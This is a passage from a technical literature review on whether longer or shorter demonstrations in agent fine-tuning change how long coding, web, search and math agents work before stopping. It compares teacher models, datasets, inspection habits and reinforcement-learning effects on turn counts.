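| Low-scoring to high-scoring set | −35% | −20% | +5.8 |
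| Ordinary to rebuilt demonstrations, GLM-5 teacher | −14% on paired tasks | −10% on solved tasks | +10.6, mostly from added tasks |
| No preference for short continuations to a preference | −7% | – | +1.6 |
| Longest to shortest success, 32-billion-parameter student | −27% | – | +1.2 |
| SWE-TRACE, ordinary to shortened | – | −10% to −11% | +2.8 to +4.2 |

In the experiments that measured the length of student runs, the runs became shorter after training on shorter or more direct demonstrations. In the two comparisons that also report demonstration length, the length of student runs changed less than the length of the demonstrations. We would expect this if students learn partly from the demonstrations and partly keep the habits they had before training.

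However, no study that measured student runs changed only the length of the demonstrations. The rebuilt demonstrations contain fewer steps in which the agent reopens part of a file it has already read. The share of such steps among all file views fell by 31% in the paired demonstrations and by 19.5% in the student's own runs. The student may therefore be learning working habits from the demonstrations, with the length of its runs as a side effect.

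A related experiment suggests that a learned preference for brevity can also shorten an agent's runs on tasks it fails. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary computer programs and was trained to prefer shorter successful runs over longer ones. The method was preference training, which shows a model better and worse examples, rather than plain imitation. On 70 tasks that this agent and two comparison models all solved, its runs averaged 8.19 steps, against 9.13 for an agent trained with another method. On 93 tasks that all three failed, its runs averaged 26.72 steps, against 29.87 for the other agent.

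Both reductions are about 10%. The agent needed fewer steps on the tasks it solved, but on those it failed, it may have either wasted fewer steps or given up sooner. Giving up sooner would matter for the hypothesis about early stopping, because an agent that learns to be brief from easy successes could abandon hard tasks.

### Does greater length help?

In every matched comparison, the student trained on shorter demonstrations did at least as well as the one trained on longer ones. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a large benefit from longer demonstrations should have appeared in at least one comparison.

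Shorter demonstrations don't seem to be better in themselves either. The student trained on the shortest CoderForge runs did no better than the one trained on random runs. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Yunze Han (2026) selected 500 demonstrations with a score that included each run's step count relative to the median for the same task. Removing step count from the score barely changed how well the student predicted held-out runs (the loss rose from 0.470 to 0.472). This is limited evidence, because step counts varied little on this measure and the 7-billion-parameter student was too weak for a meaningful comparison of success rates. Removing a measure of how often the teacher repeated a failed action made a larger difference, though it was still not statistically significant.

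Where a demonstration ends may matter more than how long it is. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) trained agents to write research reports by alternating between drafting and further research. It cut off each of a teacher's runs after the highest-scoring draft. The student trained on these shortened runs scored 46.7 for report quality, slightly above the 45.8 scored by the student trained on the full runs. The full runs demonstrated over-persistence, since the teacher kept working after its best draft.

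Additional steps can also be worth copying. Li, Liu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to compare pairs of successful runs on the same task without seeing their quality scores. In one pair, both runs made the same one-line fix. One stopped after reading the code and never confirmed that a test passed. The other reproduced the bug, ran the existing test and added tests for unusual cases. Claude preferred the run with the tests, but the run without them had the higher Trajectory Quality Score. Selecting for tidy runs can therefore discard examples of checking along with unnecessary steps. None of these experiments compared demonstrations that were longer only because the teacher checked its work.

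## Comparisons between teacher models and between datasets

In comparisons between teachers, the teacher with the longest demonstrations trained the best students. Length may not be the reason, because teachers also differ in how they work, and few of these experiments separate a teacher's way of working from the number of turns it takes. But when a single teacher solves the same task in several ways, its longer runs do not train better students.

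### Four teachers on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues built their Terminal-Lego tasks from Stack Overflow questions that had an accepted answer. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each question into a task by writing instructions, input files, a reference solution and tests, with each part building on the earlier ones. An automatic check ran each reference solution and kept the task only if its tests passed. Of 36,846 candidates, 15,389 passed.

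The researchers collected runs from four teachers in the same harness and selected about 8,100 tasks that all four had solved. They trained students with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on each teacher's runs and tested each student three times on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then repeated the comparison on about 1,700 of these tasks, using only runs without error messages.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | Qwen3.5-Plus | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
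|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own score | 69.4% | 56.2% | 52.5% | 39.3% |
| Turns per demonstration | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 8-billion-parameter student | 5.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 10.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 15.5% | 19.5% | 17.2% | 20.6% |
| Error-free runs: turns | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Error-free runs: 32-billion-parameter student | 10.5% | 15.4% | 11.2% | 19.1% |

The main results look like an effect of length. Claude is the strongest agent of the four, but it gave the shortest demonstrations and trained the weakest students. DeepSeek, the weakest agent, gave the longest demonstrations and trained the strongest students. The tasks were the same and every run succeeded, so differences in task difficulty or failed runs can't explain the pattern.

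Claude's demonstrations are also close to one-shot answers. They average 3.8 turns, and at least one of those only confirms that the task is finished, because the harness makes an agent declare completion twice. That leaves fewer than three turns for doing the work and reacting to the results. Claude may need so few turns partly because the same model wrote the tasks.

However, four teachers are too few to establish a trend, and GLM-5 trained a better 32-billion-parameter student than Qwen3.5-Plus did with shorter demonstrations. In the same paper, students trained on three samples of a single dataset differ by up to 2.7 percentage points, so the 1.1-point gap between DeepSeek's student and GLM-5's could easily be chance. The 5.1-point gap between DeepSeek's student and Claude's, a difference of about 14 successes in 267 attempts, is less likely to be.

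DeepSeek's student also had nearly twice as many teacher turns to learn from, because DeepSeek's runs contain about 59,000 turns in total and Claude's about 31,000.

The error-free runs are the best evidence that something other than length matters. DeepSeek's runs are only half a turn longer than Qwen3.5-Plus's, but the larger student trained on them scored 7.9 points higher, or about 21 more successes. That student also beat the one trained on Qwen3.5-Plus's full set, which had longer demonstrations and almost five times as many of them.

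DeepSeek's demonstrations also left the larger student with a higher final training loss, 0.18 compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the other three teachers. Yang and colleagues think the student had more to learn from DeepSeek because DeepSeek's habits were further from its own.

### Inspecting before acting

Yang and colleagues argue that demonstrations teach well when the teacher looks at the relevant part of the environment before changing it. To measure this, they define the targeted observation ratio:

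ratio = actions that follow a relevant inspection ÷ all actions

Inspections are commands such as listing a folder, reading a file or searching for text. Actions include editing files, installing packages and running scripts. An inspection is relevant to an action if it was of the file the action uses or the folder that contains that file.

Suppose the agent fixing the calendar reads the month-drawing file, edits it, creates a January test in the tests folder and runs the test. The last three steps are actions, and only the edit follows a relevant inspection, so the ratio is one third. If the agent also lists the tests folder before creating the test, all three actions follow a relevant inspection and the ratio is 1.

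The ratio was 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek. This order matches that of the 32-billion-parameter students' scores, including the two teachers that are misordered by turn count. But four values would match by chance one time in 24, so this is weak support for a measure designed to explain these results.

The ratio is also a poor measure of revision. When a turn in DeepSeek's runs combines inspections and actions, the agent inspects only after acting 48% of the time, presumably to check the result. These checks raise the ratio only if the agent then acts on the same file again. Running a script counts as an action, so rerunning tests after a repair can lower the ratio.

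In a more controlled comparison, the researchers selected 1,100 successful DeepSeek runs with high ratios and 1,100 with low ratios on the same tasks. The ratios averaged 14.3% and 11.1%. The larger student scored 14.6% when trained on the high-ratio runs and 11.8% when trained on the low-ratio runs. This 2.8-point gap in scores is barely larger than the gap between samples of a single dataset.

The ratio predicts scores poorly elsewhere in this pool of tasks. The longest successful runs from the earlier comparison had an average ratio of 14.8%, higher than the set selected for high ratios. Yet the larger student scored only 12.7% when trained on the longest runs, compared with 13.8% when trained on a random selection. The paper does not explain how the longest runs could have a higher average ratio than runs selected for high ratios.

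### Leaving inspections out of the training loss

To test whether students need to learn inspection itself, Yang and colleagues masked the inspection-only turns in DeepSeek's 8,100 runs. Masking keeps a turn in the history but leaves it out of the loss. They then masked fewer turns, comparing targeted inspections, which support a later action, with untargeted ones.

| Masked turns | Turns still in the loss | Score, 32-billion-parameter student |
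|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 20.6% |
| All inspection-only turns | 4.4 | 13.8% |
| Half of the targeted inspections | 6.5 | 17.2% |
| The same number of untargeted inspections | 6.5 | 19.7% |
| The same number of inspections at random | 6.5 | 19.1% |

Masking all the inspections lowered the larger student's score by a third. The smaller student's score fell from 10.5% to 3.8%, close to the 2.5% it scored before training.

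But the full mask also removed 40% of the turns the student was learning to produce, which could account for some of the drop. In addition, the student learned to act on file contents that the teacher had looked up, but not to look them up itself, which it had to do in the evaluation. This mismatch may be why it did worse than Claude's student, which had learned from even fewer turns per demonstration.

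The full mask removed 2.9 turns per run, but the paper's analysis of DeepSeek's whole collection implies only about 1.4 inspection-only turns per run. Another 1.8 turns per run contain no recognised command, and the numbers would roughly match if the mask covered those too. In that case, the student may also have missed much of its training in when to stop, because many of those turns are probably ones in which the agent declares the task complete.

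The smaller masks address part of the objection about training material. They all remove the same number of turns, yet masking targeted inspections did more harm than masking untargeted ones, which suggests that an inspection's relevance matters. The difference is only 2.5 points, however, and the paper's text gives 17.6% instead of 17.2% for the targeted mask.

However, these masks remove only 0.8 turns per run, all of them inspections, so they cannot show how much of the drop from 20.6% to 13.8% came from losing inspections and how much from losing 2.9 turns of any kind. A better control would mask 2.9 turns per run, chosen at random from the whole run.

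### Telling Claude to inspect more

Yang and colleagues also changed a teacher's behaviour directly by instructing Claude to inspect the environment thoroughly first, and to change files only after verifying their contents and the folder structure. Claude then produced new demonstrations for the same 8,100 tasks. Its targeted observation ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the larger student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%, level with GLM-5's student. Claude itself solved 95.4% of the full task collection, up from 88.7%.

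This is the best evidence for the inspection account, because the teacher and the tasks stayed the same. But it does not rule out length as an explanation, because Claude almost certainly took more turns with the new instructions, and the researchers do not report how many it took.

In this harness, inspection and length are hard to separate. An agent sees no output until its turn ends, so it needs at least two turns to read a file and then change it based on what it contains. Demonstrations as short as Claude's leave little room for this.

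That could reconcile the teacher comparison with the experiment on short and long successes. DeepSeek's shortest runs on hard tasks already averaged 8.9 turns, enough to inspect, act and check, so three more turns added little. On this reading, very short demonstrations are harmful because they leave out useful steps, and extra length stops helping once those steps are present. This also fits the finding in *OpenThoughts-Agent* that dropping runs of fewer than five turns improves a student.

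Without turn counts for the students, these experiments cannot show whether Claude's students gave up earlier than DeepSeek's.

### Formatting and working style

Other teacher comparisons confirm that the strongest agent is not always the best teacher. *OpenThoughts-Agent* describes a test in which five teachers worked on the same mix of tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest agent, but its 8-billion-parameter student was the weakest on all three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, that student scored 3.8%, while the student of GLM-4.7, an older model, scored 8.6%.

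The best teacher also depended on the benchmark. The student trained on Kimi K2.5's demonstrations scored higher than the one trained on GLM-4.7's at fixing software bugs (33% against 28%) but lower on the terminal tasks of OpenThoughts-TBLite (14% against 18%). The paper gives no turn counts for the five teachers, but no single trait, including length, could explain both results.

Turn counts can also reflect how a teacher formats its output. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers on tasks where an agent must locate the code responsible for a bug. OpenAI's o3-mini often wrote its reasoning in one turn and acted in the next. After training on o3-mini's successful runs, the student only wrote reasoning and never called a tool. The researchers then merged each reasoning turn with the action that followed, which kept the same content in fewer turns. Training on these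 merged demonstrations improved the student's bug fixing.

Students also pick up a teacher's style of working. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared how often coding agents perform different sequences of actions, scoring divergence from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1 (no overlap). A 32-billion-parameter student differed from its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 0.25. Models from the same family but different generations differed by 0.52 on average, and the same model in two harnesses by 0.53.

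The student and its teacher even shared their most distinctive habit, creating a file and then running a test. Oderinwale did not measure the student before training, so some of the similarity may have been there already. Still, the result fits the earlier point that a student's run length may be a side effect of the habits it copies.

### Comparing datasets

Students trained on demonstrations of about the same length can score differently depending on the dataset. Yang and colleagues compared 15,000 Terminal-Lego runs with three samples of the same size from the invented tasks in the Nemotron terminal corpus. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the teacher for both datasets. Runs averaged 8.2 turns in Terminal-Lego and 7.9 to 8.0 in the samples. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 24.3% after training on Terminal-Lego and 19.9%, 17.2% and 17.9% after training on the samples.

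Length cannot explain this gap, though the source of the tasks might, since Terminal-Lego draws on problems that real users had. But about 84% of the Terminal-Lego runs succeeded, compared with about 32% of the corpus's runs on invented tasks, and most of the runs on invented tasks were incomplete. If the samples were typical of the corpus, the student trained on Terminal-Lego was also trained on many more successful and completed runs.

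*OpenThoughts-Agent* isolates the choice of tasks better, using one teacher and 10,000 runs from each of 95 task sources. Across these sources, the 8-billion-parameter student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranged from 0.4% to 10.9%, a wider range than in the paper's comparison of teachers. Researchers who change both the task source and the demonstration length could therefore easily mistake one effect for the other.

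Xie and colleagues list results for several software datasets, including R2E-Gym, which consists of bug-fixing tasks, and SWE-Play, which also covers writing tests and building libraries. Their own dataset, Hybrid-Gym, consists mainly of tasks in which the agent must find a particular piece of code. All the student models started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved 7.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training.

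| Dataset | Demonstrations | Steps per demonstration | Tasks the student solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 40.2 | 20.6% |
| SWE-Play | 704 | 72.9 | 31.2% |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 33.2 | 34.4% |
| Hybrid-Gym | 4,470 | 39.1 | 32.4% |
| SWE-smith | 5,016 | 26.7 | 40.2% |

The dataset with the shortest demonstrations produced the best student, and the one with the longest produced the fourth-best. Scores follow the number of demonstrations more closely than their length. The step counts are uncertain, because the figure for SWE-Gym appears to be a count of messages instead of turns, and the others may be too.

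Within their own dataset, Xie and colleagues found the opposite. Training on the longest quarter of the runs gave much better results on bug fixing than training on the shortest quarter, and it reduced how often the student submitted nothing. But they pooled runs from different kinds of tasks. Runs that locate the code behind a reported bug average 52 steps, while the other three kinds average 27 to 29. The longest quarter therefore probably consists mostly of bug-report runs, which are the closest to the benchmark.

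### Long demonstrations from chains of pull requests

Most of the demonstrations so far show a single change to a project. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) presents a way to make longer ones from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers review. Later pull requests often extend or repair earlier ones, so the researchers linked up to five that refer to one another and had an agent work through them in order:

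1. A language model describes the purpose of each pull request without giving away the solution.
2. The agent writes the first change. Its own code carries over to the next stage, so it has to live with its earlier mistakes.
3. GLM-4.6 compares each change with the one the developers made and scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.8, the agent gets written feedback and can revise its work up to three times.
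4. The researchers discard runs that still fall short.

The resulting 239 demonstrations averaged 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls, about twice the length of CoderForge's. GLM-4.6 was both the teacher and the main student, so any improvement did not come from copying a stronger model.

The researchers compared this set with three existing datasets and two variants of their own. One variant contains single pull requests, and the other links pull requests that are adjacent in time but not necessarily related. The average in the table covers six tests, including Toolathlon, which requires agents to use many different tools, and SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. The number of weight updates is an estimate that assumes the published settings (two passes in batches of 64) for every dataset.

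| Training data | Demonstrations | Weight updates | SWE-bench Verified | Toolathlon | SciCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60.8% | 15.7% | 6.2% | 44.1% |
| Linked pull requests | 239 | 7 | 63.2% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 47.5% |
| Adjacent pull requests | 600 | 19 | 61.6% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 42.5% |
| Single pull requests | 2,786 | 87 | 16.6% | 12.0% | 15.4% | 31.5% |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 8 | 61.8% | 0.0% | 16.9% | 43.6% |
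| SWE-smith | 66,000 | 2,060 | 40.4% | 9.3% | 12.3% | 37.3% |
| CodeAgent | 59,939 | 1,870 | 18.4% | 5.6% | 1.5% | 28.1% |

Only the linked pull requests raised the average, and about four-fifths of the gain came from Toolathlon and SciCode. Single pull requests produced the same SciCode score as linked ones, so that improvement was not specific to long demonstrations. The Toolathlon score rose by 47% in relative terms, which amounts to eight more tasks solved if the test has 108 tasks, as the scores imply.

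Much of the advantage over the other datasets exists because training on them made GLM-4.6 worse. Several differences besides length could explain this:

- **Teacher:** GLM-4.6 learned from its own runs in the linked set, but from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in SWE-smith and from a mixture of models' in CC-Bench.
- **Amount of training:** About seven updates can hardly damage a model, while 2,060 can. CC-Bench, with eight, also left the average almost unchanged.
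- **Harness:** The teachers worked in different harnesses, so the datasets demonstrate different tools and formats.
- **Filtering and feedback:** Only the method behind the linked set is known to have included written feedback and a strict score threshold.

The filter alone can have a large effect. In a separate test on 1,181 tasks, GLM-4.6 solved 61.8% of SWE-bench Verified after training on filtered runs and 9.0% after training on unfiltered ones. The paper does not state whether the single pull requests went through the same filter. The benchmark consists of single bug fixes, so the drop to 16.6% for the student trained on those pull requests looks more like the result of poor data than of short demonstrations.

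A closer test of length compares two versions of the linked set. In the shorter version, some chains were unfinished and demonstrations averaged about 59,000 tokens. Completing those chains raised the average to about 85,000. *daVinci-Agency* reports relative gains of up to 8% from the longer version on SWE-bench Verified and on a test of customer-service conversations. This is some of the better evidence for long demonstrations, because the added turns contain new work. But the longer version also has 43% more text and more finished chains, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

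The trained models did not work longer. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-4.6 used about 114,000 fewer tokens per task after training, and Qwen3-32B about 289,000 fewer. Tool calls fell by up to 26% on that benchmark and by up to 13% on Toolathlon. A model that had simply learned to match the length of its demonstrations should not have used fewer tokens and tool calls, unless its runs had been even longer before training.

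When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, GLM-4.6's lead over the other models on SWE-bench Verified grew. This is consistent with better use of long runs, which is closer to persistence than a high turn count is. The only evidence on revision is one example, a bug fix in Django, a Python web framework. The trained model wrote code that would have called itself forever, but corrected it before running it. The untrained model searched irrelevant files and avoided a configuration error instead of fixing it. The researchers did not count how often either model revised its work.

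## Evidence from web, search and tool-use agents

Search and web tasks test premature stopping more directly than software tasks do. A search agent can answer at any moment, even before its first search, whereas a coding agent that stops after three turns usually has no patch to submit. A search agent's turns are also short, often just a query or a click, and it rarely has a test it can run to check its answer. Experiments on these tasks confirm that agents sometimes stop too soon, but provide little evidence that longer demonstrations fix this.

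### What happens when an agent has to look again

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B six actions on a web page: click, type, scroll, go back, search, or stop with an answer. They tested it on 62 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of real websites. Most WebArena tasks take about six steps, and the harness allowed 30. Whenever the agent chose to stop, the harness prompted it to think again and then let it continue.

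The agent reversed its decision to stop about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from about 23% to at least 28%. In one run, it had stopped because the address book displayed the right address. When it looked again, it noticed that the task was to change the address, and went back to do so. Making the agent think longer before each action, with a similar amount of computing, raised the success rate by less than three percentage points, probably because thinking doesn't add new information.

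The improvement is about three tasks out of 62. Repeatedly prompting the agent to check again also led it to replace some correct answers with wrong ones, and its success rate on map tasks fell.

Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ten Turns*, found something similar with a stronger search agent. Its average accuracy on three sets of research questions rose as they increased the minimum number of turns it had to spend using tools. The agent was therefore still stopping too soon on some questions, even after extensive training in searching.

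Neither experiment explains why the agents stopped when they did. Shen, Bai and colleagues had not trained Gemma on web demonstrations, so its behavior came from Google's training or from the prompt.

### Longer training contexts for web agents

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, ran an experiment similar to Dang and colleagues' cuts but with longer contexts. They built a wiki, a news site and a shop, each in six designs, most of them modelled on different periods of the web. GPT-5, as the teacher, followed plans that people had refined and produced 757 successful trajectories. Ishmam and Marino then trained copies of Qwen3-4B with context limits from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens and tested them on the sixth design.

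Success mostly rose with the context limit. The best student, trained with the highest limit and three passes through the data, solved 38.5% of the tasks. Students with the lowest limit generally did worst on every site, and longer contexts helped most on tasks that span several sites.

However, the limit probably removed parts of web pages more than it removed later turns. At each turn, the agent receives the full current page and its own earlier responses, but not earlier pages. A wiki page is about 22,000 to 25,000 tokens long, which exceeds even a 16,384-token limit. A student trained at that limit would have received incomplete pages from its first turn on the wiki. Multi-site tasks need more steps than news tasks, which would be consistent with a benefit from training on later turns, but many multi-site tasks also involve the wiki.

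The text within each turn also mattered. When Ishmam and Marino trained the student only on the teacher's actions, it solved 23.3% of the tasks. When they added the teacher's thoughts, plans and memory notes, it solved the 38.5% reported above. This addition made the demonstrations longer in tokens but not in turns. Part of the gain may come from a better match with the evaluation, which required every student to write thoughts, plans and notes.

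Better results were associated with shorter runs. Ishmam and Marino attribute this to agents that can't make progress and keep taking irrelevant actions until they reach the 30-step cap. So a low success rate on these tasks is often a sign of over-persistence.

How a student is trained can affect when it stops, even when the demonstrations stay the same. In one comparison, students trained with LoRA had shorter runs and much lower success than fully trained students. Ishmam and Marino attribute this partly to the LoRA students' tendency to stop earlier with wrong answers.

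### Shorter demonstrations for search and mathematics

Cao and colleagues tested shorter demonstrations on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They took GPT-4.1's successful runs of four or more steps, showed the model each solution, and asked it to solve the same question again more concisely. This reduced the average from 4.98 steps to 2.65.

Removing nearly half the steps from the teacher's runs hardly changed the students' accuracy. On 500 questions, a student based on Qwen3-4B went from 66.6% to 66.4% (one fewer correct answer), and one based on Llama 3.2 3B went from 61.6% to 62.0% (two more). The shorter runs may be slightly unnatural, because a teacher that has seen the solution can go directly to the right article without showing how it knew where to look.

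Cao and colleagues' aim was to reduce the students' habit of repeating themselves, which they call stagnation. Their main measure gives each turn i a score:

Sᵢ = max ROUGE-L(turn i, turn j), over all earlier turns j

Here a turn means the agent's thought and action, without the environment's reply. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that nearly repeats a search query from three turns earlier therefore scores close to 1, even if it did something else in between. Some students reached about 0.9. Two other measures, one based on similarity of meaning and one on another model's judgement, closely agreed with this score.

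The researchers compared the concise demonstrations with their own method, which also trains on the student's runs. For each question, the method makes the teacher's run more probable relative to the student's. The correction is stronger when the student repeated itself more than the teacher did or gave a different answer. The method raised the two students' accuracy on HotpotQA to 70.8% and 67.0%. Across eight students and several benchmarks, it shortened the average run from 4.14 turns to 3.66.

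In this experiment, better agents took fewer turns because they spent less time repeating steps without making progress. A second round of the same training on mathematics problems improved the Llama student further. Over the two rounds, its stagnation score fell from 0.68 to 0.35 and its accuracy rose from 55.5% to 61.2%.

Removing long demonstrations also did not reduce accuracy in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where student models solve competition mathematics problems and can run Python code as they work. The researchers lowered the maximum demonstration length from 32,000 tokens to 16,000, dropping longer demonstrations instead of shortening them. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 82.5% on HMMT25, a set of problems from a 2025 tournament, and barely changed on a second set, BeyondAIME (53.0% to 53.3%).

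Cheng and colleagues conclude that the filter keeps students from imitating length for its own sake. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the students' runs became shorter. The HMMT25 gain is also small, equal to little more than one problem if the set has the tournament's usual 30. As with the concise search runs, the safest conclusion is that the longest demonstrations were not needed.

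### More turns with less text

Cheng and colleagues also provide the clearest example of demonstrations stopping a model from answering in one shot. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking reasoned at length in text and then answered, using its Python tool an average of only 0.07 times per problem on BeyondAIME. Giving it the tool lowered its accuracy from 54.3% to 50.3%.

The researchers trained one copy of this model on 16,000 trajectories from GPT-OSS-120B and another on the same number from MiniMax-M2.7. The two teachers were about equally accurate on three tests, but GPT-OSS-120B often ran short pieces of code that built on earlier results, while MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer programs and used the tool on only two-thirds of the problems.

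| | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's tokens per response | 21,600 | 27,400 |
| Teacher's tokens per piece of code | 137 | 325 |
| Student's tool calls per problem | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Student's tokens per response | 37,200 | 68,300 |

The student that made about 24 times as many tool calls was more accurate and wrote only about half as much text, so its runs were longer when measured in tool calls but shorter when measured in text. The teacher figures come from test problems, so the training demonstrations may have had different lengths, but MiniMax-M2.7's longer responses did not teach its student to take more turns. The student seems to have learned how often to use the tool from its teacher's behavior.

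This result supports one part of the hypothesis, since a model that almost always answers in one turn can learn from demonstrations to work over many turns. But it doesn't show that the model has learned when more turns are useful. Cheng and colleagues took a student trained only on tool-use demonstrations and tested it without the tool. It still wrote programs, made up their output and continued from there. On BeyondAIME, 44% of its responses ran out of space before reaching an answer, compared with none before training. Adding demonstrations without tools lowered the share to 19%.

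Habits also appeared at different times during training. In a larger student, tool use rose sharply at first while accuracy fell, because many calls were repeated checks or loops. With more passes through the same data, the calls became useful and accuracy recovered. Cheng and colleagues report that the student later began to overfit to incidental features of the teacher's runs, such as their length. Two studies that use the same demonstrations could therefore find different effects on run length if one trained for longer.

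### Short continuations from the student's own states

If students fail mainly in situations their teachers never meet, a few teacher turns at the right point could help more than a long demonstration. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests this with a version of the DAgger approach described earlier. As in Lauffer and colleagues' experiment, the teacher takes over at a random turn from an initial student trained on full demonstrations, but here the teacher continues for anywhere from a single turn to the rest of the task. The researchers then train a new student on these continuations together with full demonstrations.

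The researchers used three benchmarks to compare this method with collecting more full demonstrations. HotpotQA allows up to 5 turns, and the student model tested on it had 3 billion parameters. OpenThoughts-TB-Dev, a set of 70 terminal tasks, allows up to 32 turns, and its student had 8 billion parameters. ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation in which an agent might have to find and heat a sandwich, allows up to 50 turns, and its student had 0.5 billion parameters.

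The table shows how many percentage points each student scored above or below the best student trained only on full demonstrations. Some values come from combining differences reported in the paper. A dash means the researchers did not test that length.

| Teacher turns per continuation | HotpotQA | Terminal tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −3.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | – | – |
| 3 | +0.6 | +5.4 | −2.7 |
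| 5 | – | – | −0.7 |
| Up to the end | +0.6 | +6.0 | +1.1 |

The terminal tasks provide the strongest evidence for short continuations. A student trained on 760 full demonstrations and 760 continuations, each with three teacher turns, beat the best student trained only on full demonstrations, at 83% lower teacher cost. The largest set of full demonstrations had 15,209. The size of the advantage is uncertain, with a margin of error running from 0.4 to 10.4 points. On HotpotQA, continuations with two teacher turns gave a small but statistically clear advantage at 20% lower cost.

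On ALFWorld, by contrast, only continuations that ran to the end scored above the best student trained on full demonstrations, and that lead is within the margin of error. According to an earlier abstract of *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, short continuations beat full demonstrations on all three benchmarks at matched budgets, but the later results support this for only two.

These experiments separate two things that long demonstrations usually do together: include the situations the student gets into, and show what to do over the next several turns. Including the situations was not enough on the terminal tasks, where single-turn continuations left the student no better than it was initially. Two more teacher turns raised its score by 7.8 points. A single turn may show a sensible command but not how to respond to its result.

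How much of the teacher's continuation a student needs seems to depend on the task. On the terminal tasks, students scored only 0.6 points higher when the teacher finished the task than when it stopped after three turns, well within the margin of error. On ALFWorld the gap was 3.8 points, perhaps because finding and using an object takes many moves. HotpotQA is a weak test of this because few continuations there can be long. Limiting them to three turns saved only 4% of the teacher's cost.

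Late teacher turns sometimes seemed to lower accuracy. In one variant, the teacher took over only from failed student runs, and the researchers kept only its successes. Removing everything after the third teacher turn raised HotpotQA accuracy by 0.34 points, and removing everything after the fifth raised ALFWorld accuracy by 1.4 points. The researchers suspect that long continuations often come from a teacher that struggled before succeeding. However, the ALFWorld gain is not statistically significant, and the HotpotQA gain is barely significant and is one of a dozen such comparisons.

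The study mainly measures accuracy and cost, so it does not establish whether short continuations make students stop sooner. Many of the continuations end without a finish action, as in Dang and colleagues' cuts, but this study's training data also include full demonstrations. That may be why students could learn from fragments without losing the ability to finish.

### Longer runs without longer demonstrations

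Many search agents go through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks itself and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. This can change how long an agent works on a task without any demonstrations, so comparing the number of tool calls it makes before and after its whole training does not isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

Gao and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning without a demonstration stage. They prompted it to search and read web pages and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each attempt could last up to 128 turns. In the second stage of training, they kept only questions that needed at least five tool calls.

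After 200 training steps, the longest runs had grown to about 40 tool calls, and some runs during training exceeded 100. Accuracy rose by 15 points on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and by 22 points on xBench-DeepSearch, which tests difficult searches. In one example, the trained agent found the correct answer and then used more turns to verify its earlier conclusions, which counts as persistence here.

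The growth in the longest runs doesn't show how much the average run changed. QwQ-32B could also make many calls before this training. In the same example, the untrained model, run in a different search harness, searched extensively and found the relevant articles, but missed key information in them and kept a wrong conclusion. The trained agent's advantage there was in reading and checking what it found.

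Gao and colleagues argue that low turn limits teach agents to search briefly. An earlier system, Search-R1, trained with a limit of about four turns and learned only short searches. This would be a cause of early stopping unrelated to demonstrations. But Search-R1 also differs from Gao and colleagues' system in its models, tools and questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the turn limit.

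Shen, Bai and colleagues gradually raised the limit on turns during reinforcement learning, so that their web agent first learned to complete tasks efficiently and then had room to explore. They were concerned that an agent allowed many turns from the start might learn to click links without making progress. The trained agent scored 8 points higher than the untrained one on WebArena and 9 points higher on WebVoyager, another web benchmark. It searched again or backtracked on complex tasks and took direct routes on simple ones.

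Reinforcement learning can also shorten runs. In *REDSearcher* (2026), reinforcement learning after SFT reduced the agent's average number of tool calls per run from 100.6 to 90.1, while its average score on four benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 51.3. If the demonstrations had taught the agent some unnecessary searches, reinforcement learning may have removed them.

The table separates the training stages. The two SFT rows come from Cheng and colleagues' student models for mathematics, so their call counts cannot be compared with those of the search agents.

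| Study | Starting point | Training | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Reasoning model | SFT on frequent, short tool calls | 0.07 → 29.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Reasoning model | SFT on rarer, longer programs | 0.07 → 1.2 |
| Gao and colleagues | Prompted reasoning model | Reinforcement learning only | Longest runs grew to about 40 after 200 steps |
| *REDSearcher* | Agent after SFT | Reinforcement learning | 100.6 → 90.1 |

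SFT can still affect later reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues started reinforcement learning from versions of their larger student that had made 1, 8 or 16 passes through the same demonstrations. Only the eight-pass version avoided collapse. The one-pass version used its tool often but badly, and rewarding correct answers reinforced its bad habits until training collapsed. The researchers attribute the 16-pass version's collapse partly to overfitting to the teacher.

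## Other causes of longer and shorter runs

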